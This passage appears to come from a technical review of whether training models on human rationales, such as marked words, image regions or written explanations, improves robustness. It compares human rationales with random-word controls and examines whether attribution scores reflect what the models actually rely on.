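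DeBERTa trained on labels alone depended less on the punctuation, scoring 0.88 on unaltered reviews when 75% of the training reviews were altered. Attention mass and KL divergence raised this to 0.93 with either human or random words. Absolute error gave human rationales the clearest advantage, with 0.37 on flipped reviews against 0.20 for random words and 0.05 for labels alone, but its standard deviation was 0.24 over three runs. Order loss gave 0.45 for human rationales and 0.31 for random words, but much lower scores on unaltered reviews. The squared-error results are again identical for human and random words, including the measure of how closely the model's attention matched the marked words, so they probably contain an error.

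### Attention moved, but SHAP scores did not

Herrewijnen and colleagues also examined the trained models with SHAP, an attribution method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction by hiding different combinations of words. They measured plausibility as the chance that SHAP scores a marked word higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For BERT trained on all the SST snippets, human rationales raised the plausibility of the attention weights from 0.49 to between 0.74 and 0.83. They did not raise the plausibility of the SHAP scores, which was 0.64 without rationales, 0.60 to 0.62 with human rationales, and 0.61 or 0.62 with random words. The model learned to attend to the words people marked, but by SHAP's estimate its predictions depended on those words no more than before. On the full HateXplain set, human rationales raised SHAP plausibility for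 DeBERTa from 0.57 to about 0.7, but random words raised it almost as much.

A model's behaviour can change even when its SHAP score stays almost flat. In the punctuation experiment, squared error with human rationales raised BERT's F1 on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, while SHAP plausibility rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. Other attribution methods raise similar doubts. Ferreira and colleagues also find that greater reliance on plausible words does not seem to cause the out-of-domain gains.

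### Irrelevant regions in images

Researchers in visual question answering met the same problem earlier. Their models receive an image and a question about it, but tend to answer from the question alone. If "no" is the usual answer to yes/no questions in training, a model can do well by answering "no" without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this problem by changing how common each answer is between training and test.

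Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both train the model so that its answer is most sensitive to the image regions that matter. HINT takes those regions from records of where people looked, and SCR from people's written explanations. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the importance scores reversed, so that irrelevant regions counted most, and with random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is a similar dataset in which each answer is equally common in training and test.

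| Regions used in training | VQA-CPv2: HINT | VQA-CPv2: SCR | VQAv2: HINT | VQAv2: SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same model for both) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CPv2, accuracy did not differ significantly between training with relevant, irrelevant and random regions. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, which suggests that the methods helped by making the model rely less on which answers were common. The researchers then replaced the region loss with one that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applied to 1% of the training data, this loss reached 48.9% accuracy without human annotation.

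Nearly all the improvement came from yes/no questions, where "no" was the more common answer in training and "yes" was more common in the test. On questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, SCR scored 48.0% with relevant regions and 45.1% with random ones, so the relevant regions may have carried some useful information. The overall scores don't show this difference because the random regions did better on yes/no questions by enough to cancel it out.

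Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded with a method that makes fuller use of the regions. It adds four objectives to the ordinary label loss:

- **Sufficiency:** the model should answer correctly when it sees only the important regions.
- **Uncertainty:** it should spread its confidence evenly over the answers when it sees only the unimportant ones.
- **Invariance:** unimportant regions should have importance scores near zero.
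- **Alignment:** the model's importance scores should resemble the reference scores.

They tested VisFIS on three datasets. Each has in-domain and out-of-domain questions, and question types that are common in one set are rare in the other. The controls included VisFIS with random regions and a simpler model trained to answer with a different random selection of regions hidden each time. Accuracy is in percent, with the in-domain figure first.

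| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Regions hidden at random | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random regions | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

The choice of regions clearly matters here. But VisFIS with random regions did worse than training on labels alone, so comparing the random version with the full method exaggerates the benefit of correct regions. Ying and colleagues used random regions for one objective at a time and traced most of the harm to the sufficiency objective. On out-of-domain CLEVR-XAI questions, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% when only the sufficiency regions were random, probably because the model had to answer questions about objects missing from its input. Accuracy was 44.2% when only the invariance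 regions were random, so correct regions were unnecessary for that objective.

The model with randomly hidden regions is a better comparison. VisFIS beat it by 4.7 points on out-of-domain CLEVR-XAI questions but by only 1.9 on VQA-HAT, the only one of the three datasets whose importance scores came from people. In the other two, the relevant regions come from the programs that generated the images or questions, so they contain far less noise than human markings.

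Poor image data may also have held back the earlier methods. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the relevant object is often missing or wrong in the data a model receives. They report that the methods work much better when the tests account for this.

### What a random-word control can rule out

When random words work as well as human rationales on a test, the gain on that test cannot depend on which words people marked. The rationales may still contain information that does not improve the score on that test. When 25% of the training reviews contained the punctuation cue, BERT scored about the same on unaltered reviews with human words as with random ones. The scores differed only when a larger share of the training reviews contained the cue.

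When human rationales do better than random words, the choice of words mattered. But rationales may do better only because they usually consist of whole phrases and contain many opinion words, while random words are scattered and include many like "the" and "of". A stricter control would use random phrases of the same length, or words from a sentiment list. Joshi and colleagues found that a word list worked about as well on new sources as rationales for individual snippets, so a gain over random words would not show that people need to mark each text.

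Training on random words can also hurt a model, as in VisFIS. The risk is greater when researchers exclude the marked words from the random selection, since the model then learns to attend to the least relevant part of the text. A study therefore also needs to report results for a model trained on labels alone, to show whether human rationales helped or random words hurt.

Most earlier studies that found a benefit from human rationales did not compare them with random words. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe this comparison as unexplored before their study, so it is unclear how much of the out-of-domain gain in ER-Test, or of the lower bias scores on HateXplain, depended on the rationales. Pruthi and colleagues tried random words only in place of a model's explanations, so they had no such comparison for their six-point gain from human rationales on 600 film reviews. They also got that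 gain by supervising BERT's final-layer attention with a few hundred reviews, and random words later did nearly as well in a very similar setting.

Stacey and colleagues came closest to a random-word control when they shuffled the attention targets. Models trained on the shuffled targets did worse than models trained on labels alone, so the small gains from human rationales seem to depend on attention going to the right words. The training set had over half a million pairs, so there may also have been little overfitting for the noise from shuffling to prevent.

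The original 2007 experiments did not test whether contrast reviews made by removing random phrases would also have improved accuracy. Zaidan and colleagues did show that the marked phrases were informative, because an ordinary classifier did much worse when they deleted those phrases from its training reviews.

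## Do trained models rely on the words people marked?

A model's word scores can match a human rationale even when its prediction depends on something else. Plausibility measures only that match. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge unjustified confidence in the prediction.

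Training with an explanation loss directly rewards plausibility, so a rise in plausibility is expected. The usual explanation for the out-of-domain gains also assumes that the trained model relies more on the words people marked and less on spurious correlations, and that it performs better on new data for this reason.

### Matching the rationale without using it

Suppose a model has learned that "sequel" predicts a negative review, and a training text reads "I hate this sequel", with only "hate" marked. Attention regularisation in the final layer trains the start token to attend to the position of "hate". If lower layers have already moved information about "sequel" to that position, the start token can attend to "hate" as intended and still pick up information about "sequel".

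A simpler possibility is also that the start token already carries enough information to determine the label before the final layer's attention has any effect, because part of each token's representation bypasses attention at every layer. In both cases, training can satisfy the explanation loss by adjusting the final layer without changing how the other layers work.

Gradient penalties can fail in a different way, which Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) analyse for the method of Ross and colleagues in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. A gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change at one point. Suppose a model's output rises in steps as an irrelevant grey square gets lighter, and every training image falls in the middle of a flat step. The gradient there is zero, so there is no penalty, yet a large change of shade still alters the prediction. Heo and colleagues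 produced this kind of failure with a small network on two-dimensional data. The boundary between the classes ignored the irrelevant feature near the training points but curved with it elsewhere. Forcing the network to be very smooth removed the curve, but that much smoothing can also make a model less accurate.

Heo and colleagues' alternative is to alter the irrelevant features during training and train the model to still predict the right label. This becomes harder as the number of irrelevant features grows. In their linear example, D irrelevant features match the answer perfectly in training, while one relevant feature matches it with noise of variance 1/K. After training with random changes to the irrelevant features, the relevant one gets a weight of K / (K + D). If K is 10, this weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 with 90. A film review has hundreds of unmarked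 words. They got their best results by combining such changes with the gradient penalty.

### Scoring the words with a method that training did not target

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether supervision changes more than the scores it targets. They trained BigBird-RoBERTa, the type of model used in ER-Test, on 6,920 SST snippets with an absolute-error explanation loss. They trained separate models with the loss applied to top-layer attention, attention rollout or input-times-gradient. They then scored the words with all three methods and with two others that are too slow to use in training, ALTI and DecompX. ALTI estimates how much each token contributes to the output of each attention block and combines the estimates across layers. DecompX splits every token's representation into the parts that came from each input word and follows those parts through the whole network, including the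 final classifier in one version.

The table gives plausibility on the SST development set as a percentage, averaged over 15 runs. As with the SHAP scores, plausibility is how often a marked word outranks an unmarked one.

| Supervised scores | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
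| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input-times-gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Supervising attention more than doubled its plausibility but left both DecompX scores almost unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues also measured the plausibility of attention layer by layer and found that only the top layer had improved. Because an average could hide changes that cancel out, they compared how the methods ranked the words before and after supervision. Except for the supervised attention scores, the rankings differed about as much as between two runs of the label-only model.

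ALTI is the exception. Its rise from 59.0 to 64.5 is small compared with the change in attention, but too large to attribute to chance over 15 runs. On 50 Yelp reviews for which the researchers prepared rationales, ALTI rose only from 66.2 to 67.4, while attention rose from 51.9 to 69.7 and DecompX fell slightly.

Supervising rollout or input-times-gradient barely changed even the supervised scores. Both methods take every layer into account, so supervising them leaves less of the model's other computation unaffected. The researchers also chose settings and stopping points that favoured good classification, and the explanation loss of those models stayed well above the lowest they could have reached. For rollout, the loss ended at 0.064, twice the 0.032 reached by a model trained on rationales alone.

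### Forcing the whole model to agree

To see what happens when the scores do match, Ferreira and colleagues turned the explanation loss into a constraint. Instead of minimising a weighted sum, training looks for

the lowest L_label for which L_explanation ≤ b

They set the bound b close to the lowest explanation loss the model could reach without learning the labels. They adjust the weight on the explanation loss during training so that the model can't match the rationales less closely in order to classify slightly better.

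With top-layer attention, the constraint raised the plausibility score of attention to 87.6, but the DecompX score stayed at 56.8. With rollout, the scores changed for every method, with DecompX rising from 57.5 to 81.3 and ALTI from 59.0 to 87.9. The next table shows the DecompX scores alongside macro-F1 on SST and four out-of-domain test sets. "Joint" means the ordinary weighted sum of losses, and "Films" are the long reviews from 2007.

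| Training | DecompX plausibility | SST test | Films | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Joint, attention | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Joint, input-times-gradient | 57.6 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Constrained, attention | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
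| Constrained, rollout | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Constrained, input-times-gradient | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the usual account. Joint supervision of attention raised the average score on all four out-of-domain sets without increasing DecompX plausibility. Joint supervision of rollout did nearly as well, although it hardly changed any of the word scores. The two models that relied more on the marked words, as estimated by DecompX, scored lower on every test set. Ferreira and colleagues also found that plausibility did not predict out-of-domain performance across individual runs, whether they measured plausibility on SST or on the new data.

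The gains are modest. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.03 for attention on Yelp and 0.12 on the film reviews. The evidence is weaker still on IMDB and Amazon. Much of the average gain came from fewer very bad runs. On the film reviews, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 points to 2.4. A second loss could do this just by making training more stable, which would fit the random-word results.

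The constrained models are weaker evidence that relying on rationales is harmful. Under constrained rollout, F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST but only 1.5 to 2.5 points on the new sources, which looks more like a general loss of accuracy than a specific failure to generalise. The SST rationales may partly explain the drop, since they had already done badly in Carton and colleagues' tests. Relying on fuller rationales, or relying less heavily on these, might reduce accuracy less. Input-times-gradient was also unstable under the constraint, and only about one run in three reduced both losses.

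The study covers one task and one model. Ferreira and colleagues expect similar results on other tasks, but the effects Kamp and colleagues found varied so much between models that this expectation needs testing. ALTI and DecompX also needed too much memory or time for long texts, so there are no figures from them for the film reviews, where attention regularisation gave its largest gain.

### The same gap in hate-speech models

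HateXplain partly checks this result on a different task with different models. Mathew and colleagues scored the words in their recurrent network with both attention and LIME. Rationale supervision raised the plausibility of the attention scores by 14 points, but raised that of the LIME scores by only two. As in the SST experiment, most of the improvement was in the scores that training targeted.

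Another test of reliance was to remove the five words with the highest attention. As the weight on the explanation loss increased, plausibility and sufficiency improved, but comprehensiveness got worse. Removing the high-attention words therefore affected the model less, even though those words had become more like the ones people marked.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports a similar combination for BERT. It supervises one of the model's 144 attention heads, in the eighth layer, and leaves the others free. The paper counts a predicted rationale as a match if more than half of the words marked in either it or the human rationale are marked in both. On that measure, plausibility was 0.539, against 0.130 for Mathew and colleagues' label-only BERT. Comprehensiveness was slightly lower (0.417 against 0.447), and sufficiency was better (−0.013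 against 0.057, where lower is better). The label-only figures come from a different paper, so differences of this size in comprehensiveness and sufficiency may have causes other than the supervision.

### Why people prefer the supervised explanations

Strout and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare explanations from the two networks they had trained on film reviews, one with attention learned from labels and the other with sentence weights trained on rationales. Workers saw two copies of a review with its label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that one of the networks weighted most, and workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. The researchers discarded answers from workers who failed a control question and required two reliable workers to agree.

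Over 166 reviews, workers preferred the highlights from the network trained on rationales in 43% of cases and those from the network trained without them in 20%, and rated the two equal in 36%. For a third of the reviews, the two networks highlighted no sentences in common. The network trained without rationales tended to pick out plot summary. In one positive review, its top sentence described the limits that New York society places on a character, while the other network's top sentence praised the performances. Even so, workers preferred its highlights to random sentences by 57% to 16%.

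This is compatible with what Ferreira and colleagues found, because the workers judged whether the highlights supported the label, not whether the network relied on them. They saw the review, the label and the highlights, but nothing about how the network reached its decision. A sentence that calls the acting breathtaking supports "positive" whether or not the network used it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only how plausible an explanation is, since anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model.

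They cite this study as an example of explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness, but their description, of a separate component that writes an explanation afterwards, doesn't fit it well. Strout and colleagues' network computes each sentence's vector from that sentence alone, whereas in BERT information about one sentence can reach the label through the position of another. A very low weight is therefore good evidence that a sentence had little influence, but a high weight is weaker evidence that it had a lot, because the sentence's vector may barely favour either label.

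The workers saw only reviews that both networks had classified correctly. When both were wrong, the supervised network tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other network more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. This pattern must rest on about nine reviews, given the published accuracies. If it holds more widely, supervised explanations could make errors harder for users to notice. They could also be more faithful in such cases, since a sentence that points to the wrong label may well be what misled the network.

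### X-rays and saliency maps

Medical imaging offers another test, using regions of an image instead of words. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started from the common assumption that a network generalises badly when its saliency map, which scores every pixel, highlights the wrong part of the image. They built two tasks, each with a planted shortcut. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training images of sick patients came from one of two collections. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in the training images were X-rayed from the same direction. The test images reversed each pattern.

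The researchers compared several ways of teaching a network to ignore everything outside a marked region. Some methods penalised gradients outside the region, as Ross and colleagues do. Others shuffled the pixels outside it, then either trained on the shuffled images or pushed the network to represent the original and shuffled images alike. The table gives averages over ten runs. AUC measures how well the network separates sick patients from healthy ones. Overlap compares the marked region with an equal number of the highest-scoring pixels, where the scores come from input gradients. It is the area the two share divided by their combined area.

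| Training | Heart: AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Similar representations, by distance | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Similar representations, by adversary | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

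On the pneumonia task, the method with the best AUC had less overlap than training on labels alone, and the method with the most overlap did no better than guessing. On the heart task, training on shuffled images gave the highest AUC but did not improve overlap. When the researchers removed the planted shortcut from the heart data, GradMask still raised overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but raised AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

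Overlap and AUC did rise together on artificial images in which the shortcut was a small box in one corner. The shortcuts in the X-rays, source collection and viewing angle, affect the whole image, including the marked region, so no marking can separate them from the evidence. A network can also learn a useful pattern inside the region and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere, which would lower the overlap without harming its predictions. The heart regions were crude circles that excluded the edges of the image, and the training sets were small. Viviano and colleagues accept that other settings could show a closer relationship between overlap and AUC.

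### Could attribution methods be missing a real change?

All of these comparisons depend on attribution methods, which might fail to detect a real change in which words a model relies on. The punctuation experiment by Herrewijnen and colleagues provides direct evidence that this happens. Rationale supervision clearly changed how BERT classified unaltered reviews but barely changed its SHAP scores.

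Part of the problem is the plausibility measure. An average film review in that study has 456 unmarked tokens. If a model stopped using one misleading token, and that token dropped from the top of the ranking to the bottom, plausibility would rise by only 1/456, or about 0.2 points out of 100. Yet that token might have made the model fail on new data. The same change would add about 8 points in an average SST snippet, which has 12 unmarked tokens, but only if the snippet contained the misleading token.

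The objection is weaker against the broader claim that supervision makes a model rely on marked words. DecompX's score rose by almost 24 points under constrained rollout, so it can detect a broad change, but it detected none after ordinary attention regularisation. Ferreira and colleagues also checked that the words DecompX and ALTI ranked highest affected the model's confidence more than those chosen by the other methods, although this check used shortened texts, which introduce distortions. Their results are therefore compatible with a model dropping a few harmful cues, but not with a broad shift towards relying on the marked words.

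In visual question answering, Ying and colleagues found that plausible explanations went with more accurate predictions only when the explanations were also faithful. This is a correlation across individual questions, and an easy question could produce both a correct answer and a good explanation.

They also tried to measure reliance from models' behaviour, using tests based on VisFIS's sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance objectives. On in-domain questions, these tests predicted out-of-domain accuracy no better than in-domain accuracy did. A better way to check whether a model has stopped using a particular cue is to remove or reverse that cue in the test data, as Herrewijnen and colleagues did with punctuation.

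## Do written explanations help, and does their content matter?

Researchers use written explanations in three ways. They train a model to write explanations as an extra output, give it one as input with each new question, or, without further training, include a few in a prompt as part of worked examples. Results depend heavily on which use a study tested and on whether people or other models wrote the explanations.

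In 2018, Camburu and colleagues trained recurrent networks to write explanations like the human-written ones in e-SNLI. A version that predicted the label and then wrote an explanation was about 84% accurate, no more than the label-only network. Another version, which wrote the explanation first and predicted the label from that text alone, was just under 82% accurate. But among the correctly labeled examples the researchers checked, nearly two-thirds of its explanations were correct, compared with about a third for the version that gave the label first.

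The crowd workers' own explanations allowed a network to reach 97% partly because of label leakage. The workers also knew the correct label before they wrote their explanations, whereas a model that explains a new pair has to work it out.

### Explanations supplied with each question

In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues studied human-written explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions from two datasets, CoS-E and ECQA. CoS-E has one short explanation per question. ECQA, the later dataset, has longer explanations for the same questions, including why each wrong option is wrong.

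Crowd workers compared ECQA and CoS-E explanations on 120 questions and judged that 86% of the ECQA explanations added background knowledge, compared with 30% of the CoS-E ones. The researchers then classified all 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E development set and found that fewer than 12% add background knowledge. Many just contain the answer, such as "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book. Others are useless, such as "This word is most relevant". In the whole set, 59 explanations add knowledge without giving the answer away. (The paper's abstract and introduction give different figures, which conflict with each other and with its tables.) The ECQA explanations are more informative but also give away the answer more often. People who saw an explanation and the options, but not the question, picked the right option for 78% of ECQA explanations and 43%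 of CoS-E ones.

Sun and colleagues then trained T5, a model that takes in text and writes text, with explanations for 5% to 100% of the training questions. They also used QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions that each come with a general statement of fact. One question, whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, comes with the statement that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. The dataset's design ensures that these statements do not leak the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

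| Dataset | Training questions with an explanation | Tested without explanations | Tested with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | None | 57.0 | 46.1 |
| | 5% | 53.8 | 72.5 |
| | All | 48.2 | 78.5 |
| ECQA, sentences shuffled | None | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| | 5% | 54.1 | 86.4 |
| | All | 38.1 | 96.6 |
| QuaRTz | None | 70.9 | 38.3 |
| | 5% | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| | All | 64.7 | 81.5 |

The abstract reports that training with explanations for 5% of the training questions improved performance by 47% on CoS-E and 57% on ECQA. These are relative gains over a label-only model. Both models received explanations at test time, but the label-only model had never learned to use them. The 47% was also measured on only the 59 questions whose explanations add knowledge without leaking the answer. The number of correct answers on these questions rose from 24 to about 35, or 60%, which is only three percentage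 points more than the label-only model scored on the full set without explanations.

Every ECQA explanation deals with the correct option first, so the researchers shuffled the sentences to control this form of leakage. A model trained on 5% of the unshuffled explanations scored 94% with unshuffled test explanations and 77% with shuffled ones, so it had relied heavily on sentence order. Even after shuffling, the text often names the correct option and rejects the others, so an accuracy of 97% may show little more than T5's ability to find the option the text supports.

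QuaRTz provides better evidence that an explanation can help without leaking the answer. With a statement for every training and test question, T5 scored almost 11 points higher than the label-only model did without statements. With statements for only 5% of the training questions, it was still three points behind.

Without explanations at test time, every model trained with them did worse than the label-only model, and the models that had seen the most explanations did worst. The models had apparently learned to rely on the explanation for the answer. A gain with explanations at test time shows that the explanations contain useful information about those questions, but not that training on them teaches a model anything it can apply to questions without explanations. New questions do not come with explanations, although a system could retrieve ones written for earlier cases. When Sun and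 colleagues used explanations written by T5 for both training and testing, accuracy was between 44% and 46%, well below the 57% from labels alone.

#### Scoring explanations by their effect on accuracy

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, propose a score called TREU for the usefulness of a set of human-written explanations. Let A(train, test) be a model's accuracy, where L stands for questions alone and E for questions with explanations. Then

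TREU = [A(E, E) − A(L, L)] + [A(L, E) − A(L, L)]

The first bracket is the gain when the model has explanations in both training and testing. The second, an older measure called simulatability, is the gain when a model trained without explanations receives them at test time. The score can range from −2 to 2. Yao and colleagues argue that simulatability alone undervalues explanations that a model can learn to use through training. They report that TREU ranks five datasets in the same order for T5 and BART, another text-to-text model.

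Applied to the accuracies in the table above, the formula gives 0.11 for CoS-E, 0.38 for ECQA and −0.22 for QuaRTz. ECQA, the set from which people could most often guess the answer, therefore ranks first, and QuaRTz, the only set designed not to leak the answer, ranks last. The QuaRTz score is negative because the label-only model did so badly when given statements it had never seen in training. Its accuracy of 38.3% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the statements probably disrupted its answers. Yao and colleagues warn that a negative score does not necessarily mean the explanations are unhelpful.

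TREU also leaves out A(E, L), the accuracy of a model that trains with explanations and then answers without them. This is the most important figure for judging explanations as a training signal. In the TREU paper's experiments on CoS-E and ECQA, such models did worse than models trained only on labels, and Sun and colleagues found the same.

A preliminary experiment in the same paper compares explanations as input and as output. On ECQA, T5 scored 57.2% with labels alone, 98.9% when it received the human explanation, and 51.3% when it had to write one along with its answer. On an earlier version of CoS-E, the scores were 69.5%, 87.8% and 64.6%.

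### Learning to write the explanation

Writing explanations does not always lower accuracy. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used the human-written explanations in e-SNLI and ECQA to train six models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to give a label and then an explanation. (This is a different Ross from the one who penalised gradients.) Each training question appeared twice, once with only its label and once with the explanation added. In early trials this had worked better than using only the longer version, perhaps because training otherwise gave too much weight to the explanations. At test time the models received only the question.

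The researchers also shuffled the e-SNLI explanations between sentence pairs, so the models still learned to write fluent explanations, but ones that did not fit the pair. The table shows accuracy after training on 1,000 pairs with labels alone, and the change in percentage points from adding original or shuffled explanations. The edited pairs are ones that people altered to change the correct label.

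| Model | In-domain: labels only | Original | Shuffled | Edited pairs: labels only | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 66.4% | +1.1 | −2.0 | 48.8% | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| BART-base | 75.4% | +0.2 | −4.7 | 57.9% | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| BART-large | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| T5-large | 84.0% | +0.3 | −0.7 | 71.1% | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The gains from the original explanations are small, and only those for BART-large are several times their standard error. But shuffled explanations lowered accuracy for every model on both tests. If the extra output helped only by adding noise that slows memorising, shuffled explanations should have helped too. However, e-SNLI explanations use set phrases for each label, so a shuffled explanation will often point to a different label from the one it follows. The harm may come from that conflict as well as from the loss of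 useful content.

The exception was HANS, the set of pairs on which grammatical shortcuts fail, where shuffled explanations raised accuracy for three of the four models, by up to 3 points. All four label-only models scored between 50% and 53% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, so they had learned little that the explanations could have improved or damaged.

Ross and colleagues varied the number of e-SNLI pairs from 1,000 to 100,000. For BART and GPT-2, explanations tended to improve robustness in the smaller training sets. With more data, most models relied more on spurious correlations when trained with explanations than when trained on labels alone. Larger models generally gained more, or lost less, than smaller ones from the same family. BART-large, for example, did not show the decline that BART-base did in larger training sets. Size did not predict the benefit across families, and T5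 gave mixed results at both sizes.

Results for commonsense questions were less consistent. The researchers built a hard subset of questions on which common word cues point to a wrong option, but most improvements on it were no larger than their standard errors. The subset has only 372 questions, and its easy counterpart has 82.

The type of explanation made a clearer difference. ECQA has separate texts on why the right option is right and why the others are wrong, plus a version that combines the two. With 1,000 training questions, BART-large scored 48.3% from labels alone. Explanations of the right option raised this by 2.2 points, the combined version lowered it by 2.3, and explanations of the wrong options lowered it by 4.1. The longer texts still lowered accuracy after the researchers cut them to the maximum length of the others. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations help most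 when they stay close to the topic of the correct answer. They report a similar pattern for three other models, but GPT-2 medium's accuracy rose most with the combined version (by 2.6 points).

### Training on explanations written by other models

Later studies of larger models often replace human explanations with machine-written ones, which are much cheaper to produce. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to rate conversations on a five-point scale for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Three language models, each given four different prompts, produced a total of 12 ratings and 12 explanations per conversation. The researchers averaged the ratings and had one of the three models merge the explanations into a single text.

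Mistral was trained to predict ratings of three qualities using 10,000 conversations from each of six sources, giving 18 combinations of dataset and task. Adding explanations lowered the error on all 18. Since the test ratings came from the same models as the training ratings, these results mainly show that Mistral learned to predict machine ratings better. On 500 conversations rated by human experts, adding explanations to training on a mixture of all six sources lowered the mean squared error for naturalness from 0.0175 with labels alone to 0.0117.

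The benefit usually extended to sources not used in training. For naturalness, explanations lowered the error in 27 of 30 tests on such sources, though the paper mentions only one of the three exceptions shown in its table. Explanations of 25 to 50 words were nearly as useful as full-length ones, possibly because the merged texts tended to begin with an overall verdict.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the naturalness explanations with five kinds of random text. Real explanations gave lower errors than any of them, but the four kinds that used words from the real explanations still beat labels alone. Random dictionary words gave little benefit and were slightly worse than labels alone on several datasets.

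This supports the noise explanation only in part. Two of the four useful kinds drew their words from explanations of the same rating, so a low rating might come with words like "robotic" or "repetitive". Such words carry information about the label even in random order. The other two drew words from explanations of all ratings and still helped. Noise may account for that gain, but the vocabulary evidently matters, since dictionary words did not do as well. The label-only models often began to overfit after one pass through the data, so any extra training task could have helped.

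#### When the explanation comes before the answer

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B to write an explanation before its answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the training explanations, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. They tested 18 tasks, with 20,000 training examples each. Explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of arithmetic problems but lowered it on 11 tasks, including sentiment analysis and judging whether two sentences have the same meaning.

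The study also measured reliability, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of the most common answer. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin *m* and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident on every question but answers only 60% correctly, its calibration error is 0.3. Lower is better.

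Training with explanations produced lower calibration error than training on labels alone on 12 of the 18 tasks. Accuracy fell on 11 tasks, so at least five had lower accuracy but better calibration. Calibration improved most on the four arithmetic sets and a set of difficult science questions. The average error on these five sets was 0.12 before fine-tuning, 0.51 after training on labels alone and 0.06 after training with explanations.

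Zhu and colleagues found that gains in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks, and attributed both to the difficulty of the task. Some of this correlation follows from the definition of calibration error, which for an overconfident model is roughly its confidence minus its accuracy. A large rise in accuracy therefore reduces the error even if confidence stays the same. This doesn't explain why calibration improved on some tasks where accuracy fell. On those tasks, writing a new explanation for each of the ten answers may have made the answers vary more, which would have lowered the model's confidence.

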